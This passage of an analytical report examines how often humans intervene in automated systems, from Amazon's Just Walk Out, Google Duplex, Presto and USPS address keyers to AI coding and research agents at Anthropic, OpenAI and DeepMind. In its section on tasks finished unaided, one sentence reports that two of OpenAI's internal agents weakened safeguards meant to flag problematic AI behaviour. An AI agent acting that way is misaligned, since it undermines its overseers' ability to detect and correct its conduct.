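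One incident can't show how often remote workers make mistakes, and five of the six drivers who passed this bus were human. But it gives some support to the view that remote help will keep shrinking. Where the software already judges better than its human advisers, removing the advisers would reduce both interventions and errors. A log of remote sessions would not be enough to identify those cases, because this one would look like a success in which the car asked a question, a person answered, and the car drove on.

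## Products outside transport that relied on human workers

Several products outside transport have depended on workers whom customers never saw. Some have closed, so their full histories are available, which isn't yet true of robotaxis. Others have lasted long enough to show how the use of human help changes over decades. At the US Postal Service, the people who read addresses for sorting machines now handle over 95% fewer images than in 1997, but more than 700 of them still did this work in 2024.

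### Amazon's checkout-free shops

In a shop with Amazon's Just Walk Out system, customers scan a payment method on the way in, take what they want and leave without stopping at a till. Cameras and weight sensors track what they take, according to *Amazon Rethinks Cashier-Free Stores*, and the software works out the bill.

In May 2023 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that people had reviewed about 700 of every 1,000 sales in 2022, when Amazon's target was at most 50. More than 1,000 people in India were working on the system in mid-2022. The story attracted little notice until April 2024, when Amazon announced it was removing the system from its American grocery stores. A distorted version then spread, in which workers in India watched shoppers live and did the software's job.

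In response, The Information restated its report that the workers labelled images and videos to train the software, which is common practice in AI, and double-checked some sales. Amazon disputed the number of workers but acknowledged that they did both jobs. Amazon (2024) denied that its staff watch live video of shoppers to produce receipts.

Dilip Kumar, one of the system's inventors, explained the reviews in an interview with Del Rey (2024), *Amazon’s co-inventor of ‘Just Walk Out’ tech*. He said that people had labelled a large share of the early shopping trips in big stores, but not while the software was producing the receipt. People also checked some trips before the customer got a receipt, mostly those where the software's confidence was low or close to the threshold for a check. Kumar thought that 700 "sounds high" and probably combined several kinds of review. He said that people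 checked a small percentage of receipts, but declined to give the figure.

The 700 may therefore be a poor measure of how often the software needed help with a sale. Suppose that, out of 1,000 sales, people label 650 to train the software, audit 30 to measure its accuracy and check 20 because it was unsure. Once the company has enough training footage, it can stop labelling, and reviews fall from 700 to 50. The company has then met its target, but the software is unsure about as many sales as before. Labelling is still human work, so a measure of human time per sale should include it.

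Kumar gave several reasons for removing Just Walk Out from the large stores. Customers on a big shopping trip wanted to see a running total, which Amazon's Dash Cart, a trolley with a scanner and screen, could show them. The carts were also cheaper, because their cost depends on the number of shoppers, whereas the cost of Just Walk Out depends on the floor area. An Amazon spokesman said the company was also changing the stores' layouts and products, which would have required significant retraining of Just Walk Out. A new layout changes the conditions the system was trained for, roughly as a new city does for a robotaxi.

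In January 2026 Amazon was closing its last 14 Go convenience shops, where it had developed Just Walk Out, according to Fortune (2026). But other businesses were using the system in more than 360 locations, up from about 140 in April 2024, and Amazon had installed it in the break rooms of more than 40 of its own warehouses. Don Apgar, an analyst quoted in PaymentsJournal's *After Retail Closures, Amazon Pivots on Just Walk Out Technology*, considers Amazon's shops a commercial failure, not a technical one. The growth elsewhere suggests that human review doesn't make the system too expensive for small, busy shops. But outsiders can't tell whether Amazon reached its target without the percentage that Kumar withheld.

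### Google's phone calls and Facebook's errands

Google Duplex phones businesses in a lifelike voice, initially to book restaurant tables and hair appointments. When Google introduced Duplex in 2018, it said the software could recognise tasks it could not complete, such as scheduling an unusually complicated appointment, and signal a human operator to finish the call.

The share of calls that needed people seems to have fallen quickly. In August 2018 operators took over one call in five, according to Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along*, in a small test with hand-picked businesses. By May 2019 Google had opened the service to many more phones. It told the reporters of The New York Times' *Google’s Duplex Uses A.I. to Mimic Humans (Sometimes)* (2019) that a person started about 25% of the calls and stepped into about 15% of those the software started. People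 were therefore involved in

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.15 ≈ 36% of calls

In October 2020 Google's *Duplex is getting smarter and making life a little easier* put the share of fully automated calls at 99%. This figure covers "calls made by Duplex", which may leave out calls that a person placed from the start. If it does, the comparable earlier figure for human involvement is 15% rather than 36%, and the fall to 1% over 17 months was fifteenfold.

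The mix of calls had changed too, because by 2020 Duplex was also calling businesses to check their opening hours. Google had made over 3 million updates to business listings this way, compared with a little over a million bookings. Asking about opening hours is presumably easier than booking a table. If three quarters of the calls were about opening hours and 0.3% of those needed a person, the overall rate would be 1% even if 3.1% of booking calls needed one.

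In 2019, people made many of the calls because Google was unsure whether a restaurant took bookings or thought the user might be a spammer, not because the software had failed. In a New York Times test, people made three of the four successful bookings. Nick Fox, the executive in charge, said Google was not aggressively trying to eliminate human callers, because doing so could make the calls worse for businesses. Google was thus keeping people involved on purpose, although the 2020 figure suggests it soon needed very few of them.

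From 2015 to January 2018, a small group of Messenger users could ask Facebook's assistant M for almost anything, from restaurant tips to help with a purchase. Contractors checked the software's proposed replies. If a reply didn't make sense, the contractor wrote and sent a better one, which also gave the software an example to learn from, according to BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Shutting Down M, Its AI Concierge*. Checking takes a person's time even when the proposed reply is good, so better replies alone would not have removed the need for contractors.

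Facebook hoped that M would improve enough to offer to everyone, but closed it after the contractors had answered requests around the clock for more than two years. It promised the contractors other roles. At the time, Facebook was expanding another hidden workforce, adding 4,000 content moderators to the 3,500 it already had.

### Presto's drive-through orders

Presto Automation, a Californian company, sold fast-food restaurants a voice system that took drive-through orders. The system's reliance on human workers is unusually well documented, both in the reports that Presto had to file as a public company with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and in a later investigation.

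In the first version of Presto's own technology, software turned the customer's speech into text. A worker abroad, usually in the Philippines or India, read the text and entered the order, which the system then confirmed aloud. The software could not complete an order without the worker. The table combines figures from the SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025) and Presto Automation's *Form 10-Q* (2024).

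| Version | Period | Orders that a remote worker entered |
|---|---|---|
| Original, at most restaurants | From September 2022 | 100% |
| Advanced, at a few pilot restaurants | June to December 2023 | about 70% |
| Advanced, at 55 restaurants | March 2024 | about 54% |

The advanced version was improving, but in March 2024 another 108 restaurants still used the original. Assuming every restaurant took the same number of orders, remote workers entered about 84% of orders across the two versions. Even when the advanced version completed an order without intervention, someone was watching and ready to correct mistakes.

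Presto told investors that its system had a "non-intervention" rate above 95%, but that rate counted only interventions by restaurant staff. An order typed in entirely by a worker in the Philippines could therefore count as having no intervention. In January 2023 an executive complained internally that the company was quoting such figures when "AI is doing NONE of the work". In December 2023, after learning of the investigation, Presto disclosed that the average rate across restaurants using its technology was 85%, even by its own definition. The SEC found in January 2025 that Presto had misled investors, a finding the company neither admitted nor denied.

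Presto needed to rely less on human workers to make money. In its filing for the first quarter of 2024, Presto warned that its business could suffer if it did not cut the number or cost of its remote workers. The voice system brought in $0.8 million that quarter, while the whole company spent $2.7 million on research and development and lost $15.3 million from operations. Winding down the tablet business, which had supplied most of Presto's revenue, also contributed to these losses.

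Presto then removed the remote workers in a new version called Pure AI, which could still pass an order to a restaurant employee if it got stuck. Gee Lefevre, the interim chief executive, told Restaurant Business that remote workers had stepped in too often and kept the software from learning from unusual orders (*Presto plans to improve its drive-thru AI by letting it make mistakes*). Waymo's Thirumalai makes a similar argument for driving without a safety driver. Lefevre said the new version was much more efficient, but he gave no figures and was trying to attract investors at the time.

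Presto's old measure counted only the orders that restaurant staff had to finish, so removing the remote workers would have looked like a step backwards. Suppose remote workers enter 50 of every 100 orders and restaurant staff finish another 10. The "non-intervention" rate is 90%, although people handle 60 orders. If the company then removes the remote workers and staff finish 25 orders, the rate drops to 75%, although the number of orders people handle has fallen from 60 to 25. The restaurant's own employees would still have more work, because they would handle 15 more orders than before.

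Nasdaq suspended trading in Presto's shares in August 2024. McDonald's ended a separate drive-through pilot the same year. *The next wave of AI drive-thrus is here* (Lazarus, 2026) reports that Taco Bell was reconsidering a system it had installed at more than 500 restaurants after complaints spread online, including one about a prank order for 18,000 cups of water.

The startup Arc claimed in May 2026 that its drive-through system gets more than 95% of orders right without help. An order counts only if the software finished it alone and the food matched the request. This is a much better measure than Presto's because it also catches mistakes that nobody corrected. Arc had just raised $10.76 million from investors and had a strong incentive to present its results well. But if the claim is roughly right, the high share of orders that needed human help, which contributed to Presto's failure,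 was due more to the limits of 2023 models than to any lasting limit on automating the task.

At 95% accuracy, a restaurant with 400 drive-through orders a day would still have up to 20 that need a person or come out wrong. An employee would have to be available throughout the day but could cook or pack food between requests.

### An app that automated almost nothing

Nate, a shopping app Albert Saniger founded in about 2018, was supposed to use AI to complete a purchase on any shop's website after a customer tapped "buy". In April 2025 US prosecutors charged Saniger with defrauding investors. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, the technology "never achieved the ability to consistently complete e-commerce purchases" and the true automation rate was "effectively zero percent". The Justice Department quotes an FBI official who accuses Saniger of secretly employing people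 to create the illusion of automation. These are accusations rather than trial findings, but The Information had reported in 2022 that Nate used human labour in place of AI.

If the charges are true, Nate had no working software, so a human intervention rate that stayed near 100% is almost no evidence about whether human help declines as AI improves. Presto's first version was similar in that a person entered every order, but it had working speech recognition, and its successor reduced the human share. The companies behind Just Walk Out and Duplex say their software did most of the work. News stories about "fake AI" often group these products together, and a forecaster who did the same would underestimate how much working systems improve.

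### Reading addresses at the Postal Service

The US Postal Service has a much longer record. When a sorting machine cannot read an address, it sends a picture to a remote encoding centre, where a worker called a keyer types in what the machine needs to sort the piece. In the 1990s the machines could read fewer than half of the addresses they processed, according to USPS's *The Postal Service’s digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). By 2024 they could read about 99%.

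The other figures come from USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013), The Salt Lake Tribune and the letter carriers' magazine The Postal Record (2022). The annual totals for 2021 onwards are daily averages multiplied by 365.

| Year | Centres | Staff | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 55 | about 32,000 at the peak | 19 billion |
| 2012 | 2 | – | 2.4 billion |
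| About 2015 | 1 | over 1,600 | 2 billion |
| 2021 | 1 | – | 1.7 billion |
| 2022 | 1 | about 870 | 1.1 billion |
| 2024 | 1 | over 730 | 0.84 billion |

The number of images fell by about 96% between 1997 and 2024, and the number of staff by about 98%. Images fell by an average of 11% a year, or tenfold every 20 years, which is far slower than the rate at which Karpathy described Tesla adding nines of reliability. Part of the decline also came from Americans sending far fewer handwritten letters, rather than from better machines.

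The number of images fell by about 13% a year until 2012, then by only about 4% a year until 2021. It then halved within about three years, although a forecaster in 2021 could reasonably have concluded that it had levelled off at about 1.7 billion a year. Parcels sent during the pandemic may have inflated the 2021 figure, but even so, nine years of slow decline were not enough to show that the number would stay near that level.

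The Postal Service's own managers made the opposite mistake by underestimating how long they would need the centres. They planned them in the 1990s as a temporary fix, and in 2013 the service called them "virtually obsolete". But the last remaining centre, in Salt Lake City, was hiring 100 more keyers in 2022 and celebrated its 30th anniversary in April 2024.

One reason the Salt Lake City centre survived is that it took on other work. The share of addresses that machines couldn't read fell at least fiftyfold, from more than half to about 1%, but the number of images fell only 23-fold. This comparison is rough because the read rates may not cover every kind of mail. When other centres closed, Salt Lake City took over harder jobs, such as mail for people who had moved. It also processes customs declarations for parcels going abroad. Around 2015, machines could read 99% of letters but only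 about 80% of packages. Some keyers have also labelled images to train AI, which broadly fits the "last mile" paradox.

The keyers' speed has hardly changed, even though the remaining images are harder because the machines now read the easy ones. Keyers processed about 879 images an hour in 2022, or one every 4.1 seconds, compared with around 900 when the centre had about 1,070 employees, according to USPS's *On the Job*. The fall in interventions therefore brought a similar fall in human time. In the earlier example of a robotaxi company, the few remaining interventions each took half an hour, which cancelled out much of the saving.

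If machines read 99% of addresses and a keyer spends 4.1 seconds on each of the rest, human reading time averages about 0.04 seconds per piece of mail. At the same keying speed, the average in the 1990s would have been more than two seconds. Most people would call address reading automated, although hundreds of people still do it full-time.

USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* describes plans to close a centre with 227 career employees and 500 temporary ones. The career employees would get other postal jobs, but the temporary ones would get only help finding work elsewhere.

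Representatives of Canada's postal service visited Salt Lake City to study the method, then decided to make people print their addresses instead, the centre's manager told The Postal Record. Canada Post thus narrowed the operating domain, as a robotaxi company does when it stays out of the snow. This shifted a little of the work to customers, which a count of keyed images would not include.

### When a customer-service case counts as resolved

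Customer-service companies usually publish the share of cases that software resolves, and the rest is the human share. Both figures depend heavily on how a company defines "resolved". Intercom, which sells a chatbot called Fin, counts a conversation as resolved if the customer confirms that Fin's last answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. By this definition, Fin's average resolution rate rose from about a quarter of conversations at its launch in 2023 to about two thirds in late 2025.

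A customer who leaves a conversation without replying may be satisfied or may have given up. Suppose Intercom's Fin counts 67 of 100 conversations as resolved, 25 because the customer confirmed it and 42 because the customer went silent. If ten of the silent customers later phone the company, Fin resolved at most 57. Intercom charges businesses for each resolution, so it benefits from a broad definition, but its clients have an equally strong reason to object if their customers keep calling.

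The bias would have to grow a great deal to explain the whole improvement. If a quarter of the counted resolutions were false at both dates, the true share would still have risen from about 19% to 50%. Businesses also improve the help pages that Fin draws on, which may account for part of the gain. That takes human time too, though one good page can serve thousands of customers.

A company that automates a large share of its customer service may still decide to hire more people for it. The Swedish payments company Klarna announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two thirds of customer-service chats in its first month. In May 2025 its chief executive said that an emphasis on cost had lowered quality and that Klarna would recruit people again so that customers could always reach a person.

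### Why some human shares fell and others stalled

A fixed task seems to help most. Addresses have a standard form that changes little from year to year, and the early Duplex only had to book tables and appointments. M accepted nearly any request and Nate promised to buy from nearly any website, so each had far more situations to learn. Just Walk Out has spread in small shops with a limited selection but left large stores whose layouts were changing. But a narrow task isn't enough, since Presto's workers still entered more than half of drive-through orders even though customers ordered from one menu.

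Olivia Moore, an investor in Arc, told Lazarus that drive-through software has to cope with screaming children and people who change their minds halfway through an order. Its mistakes are also hard to catch, because the customer may not notice a missing item until the car has left. A mail-sorting machine, however, can compare what it has read with a list of real addresses, so it can catch many misreadings before the letter is sent on. Tests similarly help coding agents catch errors. When mistakes are easy to detect, software can attempt more cases alone, because it can refer a case to a person when a check fails instead of whenever its confidence is low.

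Volume determines whether the next improvement is worth paying for. At a wage of $20 an hour, typing one address for 4.1 seconds costs about 2.3 cents, so software that could read another 1% of the 19 billion images in 1997 would have saved about $4.3 million a year. If Presto's 163 restaurants each took 300 orders a day and a remote worker's time cost ten cents an order, automating another 1% of orders would have saved about $18,000 a year, too little to pay an engineer. Presto could expect larger savings only if it won many more restaurants, and it was running out of money.

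The rule for when a machine should ask for help implies that the consequences of a mistake matter too. A letter sent to the wrong town usually arrives late. A wrong meal can be expensive for a fast-food restaurant, which often keeps less than 5% of its sales as profit. At a 5% margin, a $10 order earns 50 cents, so remaking $3 worth of food wipes out the profit on six orders. A restaurant might therefore pay for a human check that a postal service would skip.

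These explanations rest on a handful of products, and the favourable conditions tend to occur together. The Postal Service had a stable task, a cheap way to catch errors, huge volume and tolerable mistakes, so we can't tell from its record which of them mattered most. As a government service, it could also spend decades cutting human work by 11% a year, whereas Presto lost its stock-market listing about two years after launching its own technology.

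### Which histories become public

These products are not a representative sample. The share of work done by humans at Presto and Nate became public largely because investigators exposed it, and Google announced its 99% figure because it was flattering. A company whose software reached 80% and stayed there would have little reason to publish that figure, and no regulator would demand it. Such plateaus may therefore be more common than the public cases suggest.

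The Information thinks readers ignored its 2023 story about Just Walk Out because chatbots still amazed them, and that the same facts spread in 2024 because commentators wanted to counter the excitement about chatbots.

Successes can also be overlooked, because people stop calling a technology AI once it works reliably. Few lists of AI products include the machines that read envelopes, for example. The people who back up these machines rarely make national news, and much of what outsiders know about them comes from a staff newsletter, closure notices and a union magazine.

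## How often people step in when AI agents do software and research work

An AI agent is a system that can take actions, such as editing files, running code or sending messages, as well as answer questions. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, and the companies that build agents now publish some figures on how often people step in. Most of these figures are falling, but they measure very different things.

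Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a slow web page. She may have to approve each command before it runs. She can interrupt if the agent starts rewriting the wrong file, and she may have to answer a question about which browsers matter. Afterwards a colleague reviews the new code, and either of them might correct it or redo the job by hand. Her original request doesn't count as an intervention, so a fix that took 12 approvals, one interruption, one answer and one review involved 15 interventions. A company that counts only interruptions would record one.

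Some approvals have little to do with whether the agent can do the work. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes a case at Anthropic in which its model, Claude, diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix.

### Anthropic's record of Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers the use of Claude Code, the company's own coding agent, and of the service through which other businesses build agents on Anthropic's models. The researchers could follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish, but on the service they could see only separate actions, of which they sampled 998,481. They could not read the records themselves for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify them.

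Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per Claude Code session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, a drop of 39%. The success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, which makes it less likely that they stepped in less often only because they had stopped caring about mistakes.

However, Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the success rate covers only the hardest of four task categories. Anthropic's staff also know the tool unusually well, and some of the gain may come from their learning to give it better instructions.

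Among outside businesses, about 73% of the agents' actions appeared to involve a person in some way. The true share could be lower, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as involving a person when none was. It could also be higher, because businesses might check the results later in their own systems, where Anthropic could not see.

People had some part in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users who give agents more freedom. If so, the amount of supervision depends partly on how tedious it is, and a low rate of involvement doesn't show that the agent needed little help.

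### Why experienced users interrupt more

Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions of experience. A turn begins when the agent starts work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

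Both can be true because approvals and interruptions are two ways of overseeing an agent. Newcomers who review each command before it runs can reject a bad one, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong.

Suppose each turn has ten actions, and users without automatic approval must approve all ten. In 100 turns, newcomers approve actions in 80 and interrupt five, while experienced users approve actions in 60 and interrupt nine.

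| In 100 turns | Newcomers | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals | 800 | 600 |
| Interruptions | 5 | 9 |
| All interventions | 805 | 609 |
| Minutes, at 3 seconds per approval and 2 minutes per interruption | 50 | 48 |

The total number of interventions falls by 24%, although interruptions rise by 80%. The time people spend intervening hardly changes, because one interruption takes as long as 40 approvals. The last row leaves out the time people spend watching, which could easily be the largest part of their total time.

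Experience may not be the only cause. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then must have averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have trusted the agent more, or given it harder tasks, from the start. A better comparison would follow the same people from their first session to their 750th.

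The rise in interruptions doesn't contradict the fall among Anthropic's staff either. The staff figure is the number of interventions per session at one company over time, while the customer figure is the share of turns interrupted, compared between newer and longer-standing customers. For example, a user who interrupts 5% of turns in a 60-turn session interrupts three times. A more experienced user who gets the same work done in 20 longer turns and interrupts 9% of them would average 1.8 interruptions per session.

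Anthropic expects the rate of interruptions per turn to level off as users settle into a way of working. The rate may already be leveling off among the most experienced users, but there are too few of them to be sure.

### Questions that better software would not remove

Claude Code also stops to ask for help. On the most complex tasks, it asks more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupt it. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 human interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause. These were the most common causes:

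| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why a person interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The person had enough help to go on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | The person wanted to take the next step | 7% |
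| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they had asked for | 5% |

Nearly a quarter of the agent's stops were requests for access or approval. A more skilled agent would still need to make these requests, because the user has chosen to withhold permission. People would also still interrupt because they had changed their minds or decided to do the next step themselves, reasons that together account for 12% of interruptions.

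The table is therefore some evidence that human involvement levels off. But some of the reasons for interruptions could disappear, since users could grant access in advance and an agent that knew a team's habits could choose between two approaches without asking. The reasons more likely to last involve people deciding what they want, and few of those interruptions are corrections. An interruption rate that included them could stay above zero even if the agent never made a mistake.

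### Tasks finished without help

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often agents used by researchers in the company's own laboratory need no help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates, which group tasks by how long they would take a person.

| Time a person would need | Finished unaided, March 2026 | Finished unaided, October 2026 | Fall in the share not finished unaided |
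|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 30% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 25% |

The success rate rose rapidly over seven months, doubling for the shorter tasks and nearly tripling for the longer ones. But the share of tasks that agents could not finish alone fell by less than a third in both groups. That smaller change is more relevant to forecasting human help, though the share is only an upper limit on how often people stepped in, because a researcher whose agent fails may drop the task or start another run instead of helping.

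Success also varied by type of work. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in only 25% of tasks that involved writing code for serving models (running finished models for users).

The average depends on the mix of tasks, as a robotaxi's does on its mix of roads. The same agents would finish 52% of tasks unaided if a team split its work evenly between these two types, and about 68% if monitoring made up four fifths of the work. OpenAI warns that its researchers may have changed what they assigned between March and October, so the improvement may not all come from better agents. Researchers may instead have given agents harder problems after seeing them succeed, in which case the figures understate the gain.

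An agent can finish a task unaided and still do it badly or unsafely. EconoTimes also reports that two of OpenAI's internal agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. A count of interventions would include such an incident only if somebody noticed and stepped in.

OpenAI's figures for agent use set a limit on how closely researchers can supervise. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, according to The Rundown AI, or about 46 hours. A researcher who spent an entire eight-hour day attending to agents could give them at most

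480 minutes ÷ 45.6 agent-hours ≈ 10.5 minutes per agent-hour

Agent use had grown elevenfold. Before that, a researcher had only about four agent-hours a day to supervise and could have watched all of them. Even after the increase, the most time a researcher could spend supervising each agent-hour was about four times the maximum at Waymo in February 2026, where 70 remote staff could give each moving car at most about 2.6 minutes per hour. Actual attention is probably much lower in both cases, since researchers have other work and remote staff spend time waiting.

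Researchers still do much of the work that is hard to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed criticised the agents' research judgement. When discussing ideas behind the GPT-6 Astra model, they credited people, but they said the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for the later GPT-6.2 Astra. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that "humans are still central to AI development".

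### Google DeepMind's count of code changes

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much higher figure for human involvement. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on one of its models, similarly concludes that some parts of AI research are becoming automated but people remain involved.

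OpenAI's agents finish 46% of tasks alone, and DeepMind's finish 12% of code changes alone. This doesn't show that OpenAI's agents are four times as independent, because OpenAI's figure covers tasks of a certain length that researchers had already chosen to give to agents, while DeepMind's covers code changes in general, including those that engineers never tried to delegate.

The same company could truthfully report both numbers. Suppose it makes 1,000 code changes and its engineers hand 260 of them entirely to agents. If the agents finish 46% of those alone, or about 120, people are involved in the other 880, which is 88% of the total.

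DeepMind's phrase "steer or contribute" is also broad enough that it could cover both an engineer who wrote half the code and one who typed a single sentence of guidance. So the 88% could stay the same for years while the human effort behind each change shrank.

A third measure is the share of work that AI leads. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, The Rundown AI reports. Here "led" means that Claude did most of a task from a broad request, under human supervision. The measure weights each task by the time people would spend on it, so it is more useful than a count of code changes for estimating how much work has moved to agents. But it relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and people were still supervising the work it counts.

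### When people hand over longer tasks

When agents improve, people give them bigger jobs, whereas improving a robotaxi does not make its trips much harder. Interventions per session can therefore stay level while interventions per hour of work fall. In the example below, an hour of work means work that would take a person an hour, however long the agent takes.

| | Early agent, short tasks | Better agent, short tasks | Better agent, long tasks |
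|---|---|---|---|
| Hours of work per session | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Interventions per hour of work | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Interventions per session | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Interventions in 40 hours of work | 160 | 40 | 40 |

The first and last columns both show four interventions per session, even though the later agent needs only a quarter as much help to get through the same amount of work. If users handed over eight-hour tasks, interventions per session would rise to eight, twice as many as with the early agent.

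This makes the fall among Anthropic's staff hard to interpret, because the average does not adjust for how much work each session contained. If sessions contained twice as much work by December, interventions per hour of work fell by 69%, not 39%. If they contained half as much, the rate rose by 22%.

The evidence on how sessions changed is mixed. Anthropic found that the longest one in a thousand Claude Code turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January, while the typical turn stayed at about 45 seconds. New users were joining quickly, and their short requests may have hidden longer ones from people who had used Claude Code for months. The longest turns shortened somewhat after mid-January. Anthropic thinks this may be because its user base doubled and people returned from holiday projects to narrower tasks at work.

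The growth in long turns was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic infers that people were gradually learning to trust the agent, and that existing models could already work more independently than users allowed. If so, interventions could keep falling for some time even without better models, and part of the past fall came from changes in people's habits rather than better software.

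A turn's length is a poor measure of how much work it contains, because a faster model finishes the same job sooner. Suppose an agent needs two interventions in a task that takes it an hour. If a new version still needs two interventions but finishes in half an hour, the number of interventions per hour of running time doubles, even though people help the same amount. Dividing by the time a person would need avoids this problem. This is why OpenAI's groups are useful, since they hold the length of the task roughly constant while the agents change.

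As with robotaxis, fewer interventions may not save human time if each one takes longer. An engineer who steps in after an agent has worked for three hours may have to read most of that work before she can help. If that made each intervention in the example four times as long, the better agent would save no human time.

Anthropic later reported that people using Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. We can't tell from this average whether they spend those hours supervising the agent closely or doing something else while it runs.

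### Whether the effort moves to review

When an agent works for hours without interruption, people may instead check its work at the end. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a software company whose chief technology officer had set a target in June 2025 of doubling output with AI. The study analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change, which a colleague traditionally reviews before it joins the main version.

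The company reached its target after ten months. Monthly pull requests per developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored. The total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

The company coped mainly by having software do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include a written comment, and the share of all pull requests with one fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these shares to the growth in volume, starting from 1,000 pull requests.

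| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 1,000 | 3,100 |
| A person commented | 390 | about 650 |
| A person approved without comment | 500 | about 1,460 |
| No person reviewed | 110 | about 990 |

The human review rate fell by about a quarter, but the number of pull requests that people reviewed more than doubled. Nine times as many changes as before went through with no human review. Work moved to reviewers, though much less than it would have if the company had kept its old standards.

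A falling review rate can therefore mean that reviewers have run out of time. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after, while the number approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have reached the limit of their attention. The log doesn't record whether an approval without comment followed a careful reading or a quick glance.

AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to acceptance than others by the same author in the same month, after He and colleagues adjusted for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. But most of that time may be waiting, so it doesn't measure how long reviewers spent on the work. The comparison is also only a correlation, because the AI-authored changes may have been more complicated in ways the researchers could not measure.

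The study allows a rough estimate of the total human time behind each pull request. Developers were active on 14.1 days a month before the target and 15.2 afterwards. Dividing by their output gives 0.67 active days per pull request before and 0.34 after, a fall of only 48% even though AI wrote nearly all the changes. People were still deciding what to build, instructing the agents and checking the results.

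This estimate may understate the saving, because the typical pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. But AI may not have caused all of the increase in output. The researchers more cautiously estimate that it made each developer about 1.46 times as productive, which would cut human time per pull request by about a third. They also consider the company close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools and had many newer projects, where the gains were largest.

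It is unclear whether the missing reviews mattered. Developers reversed a slightly smaller share of changes than before, and in the two weeks after an AI-authored change they were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. If that holds up, much of the old reviewing was unnecessary and the fall in human involvement is real progress. But these measures miss faults that take months to appear and code that is hard for the next person to modify. If such problems emerge, the company will only have postponed some of the human work.

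Research results can need even more checking than code. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The Rundown AI reports that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error undermined an argument, and revised 14 others. Many of the proofs also had formal versions, which let a computer check every step. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement matches the original claim, which usually takes far less time than reading the proof.

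## What intervention records can and cannot forecast

Forecasters usually consult an intervention record to learn how long a machine can work alone. If it needs help at a constant rate r, the chance that it finishes a job of length d without any help is

chance of no help = e^(−rd)

The formula divides the job into many short intervals, each with the same small chance of trouble, and multiplies together the chances of getting through each one.

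In the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's cars in California made 4.9 stops with remote help per 1,000 miles, so r is 0.0049 per mile. The formula gives the distance a car could drive at each level of reliability.

| Chance of needing no such help | Distance |
|---|---|
| 50% | 141 miles |
| 90% | 22 miles |
| 99% | 2 miles |
| 99.9% | 0.2 miles |

An average ride of 4.25 miles would have a 98% chance of avoiding these stops, but an eight-hour shift at 15 miles per hour would have only a 56% chance. Halving the rate of stops would double every distance in the table but raise the shift's chance of avoiding them to only 75%.

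### When help comes in clusters

The formula assumes that trouble is equally likely on every mile, but an event such as the San Francisco power cut makes many cars need help at once.

Suppose a fleet asks for help once per 100 miles on average. If the rate is constant, 37% of 100-mile shifts will pass without a request. If instead nine shifts in ten average 0.2 requests, and the rest fall on bad days and average 8.2, the overall average is still one request per shift, but 74% of shifts will pass without any.

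Clustering therefore makes a typical shift look better than the formula predicts, but it also makes high reliability harder to reach. If engineers removed every request on quiet days, only about 90% of shifts would be free of requests, because the bad days would remain. A company could help forecasters avoid this problem by publishing the share of trips that needed no help alongside the average rate.

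### What a clean record proves

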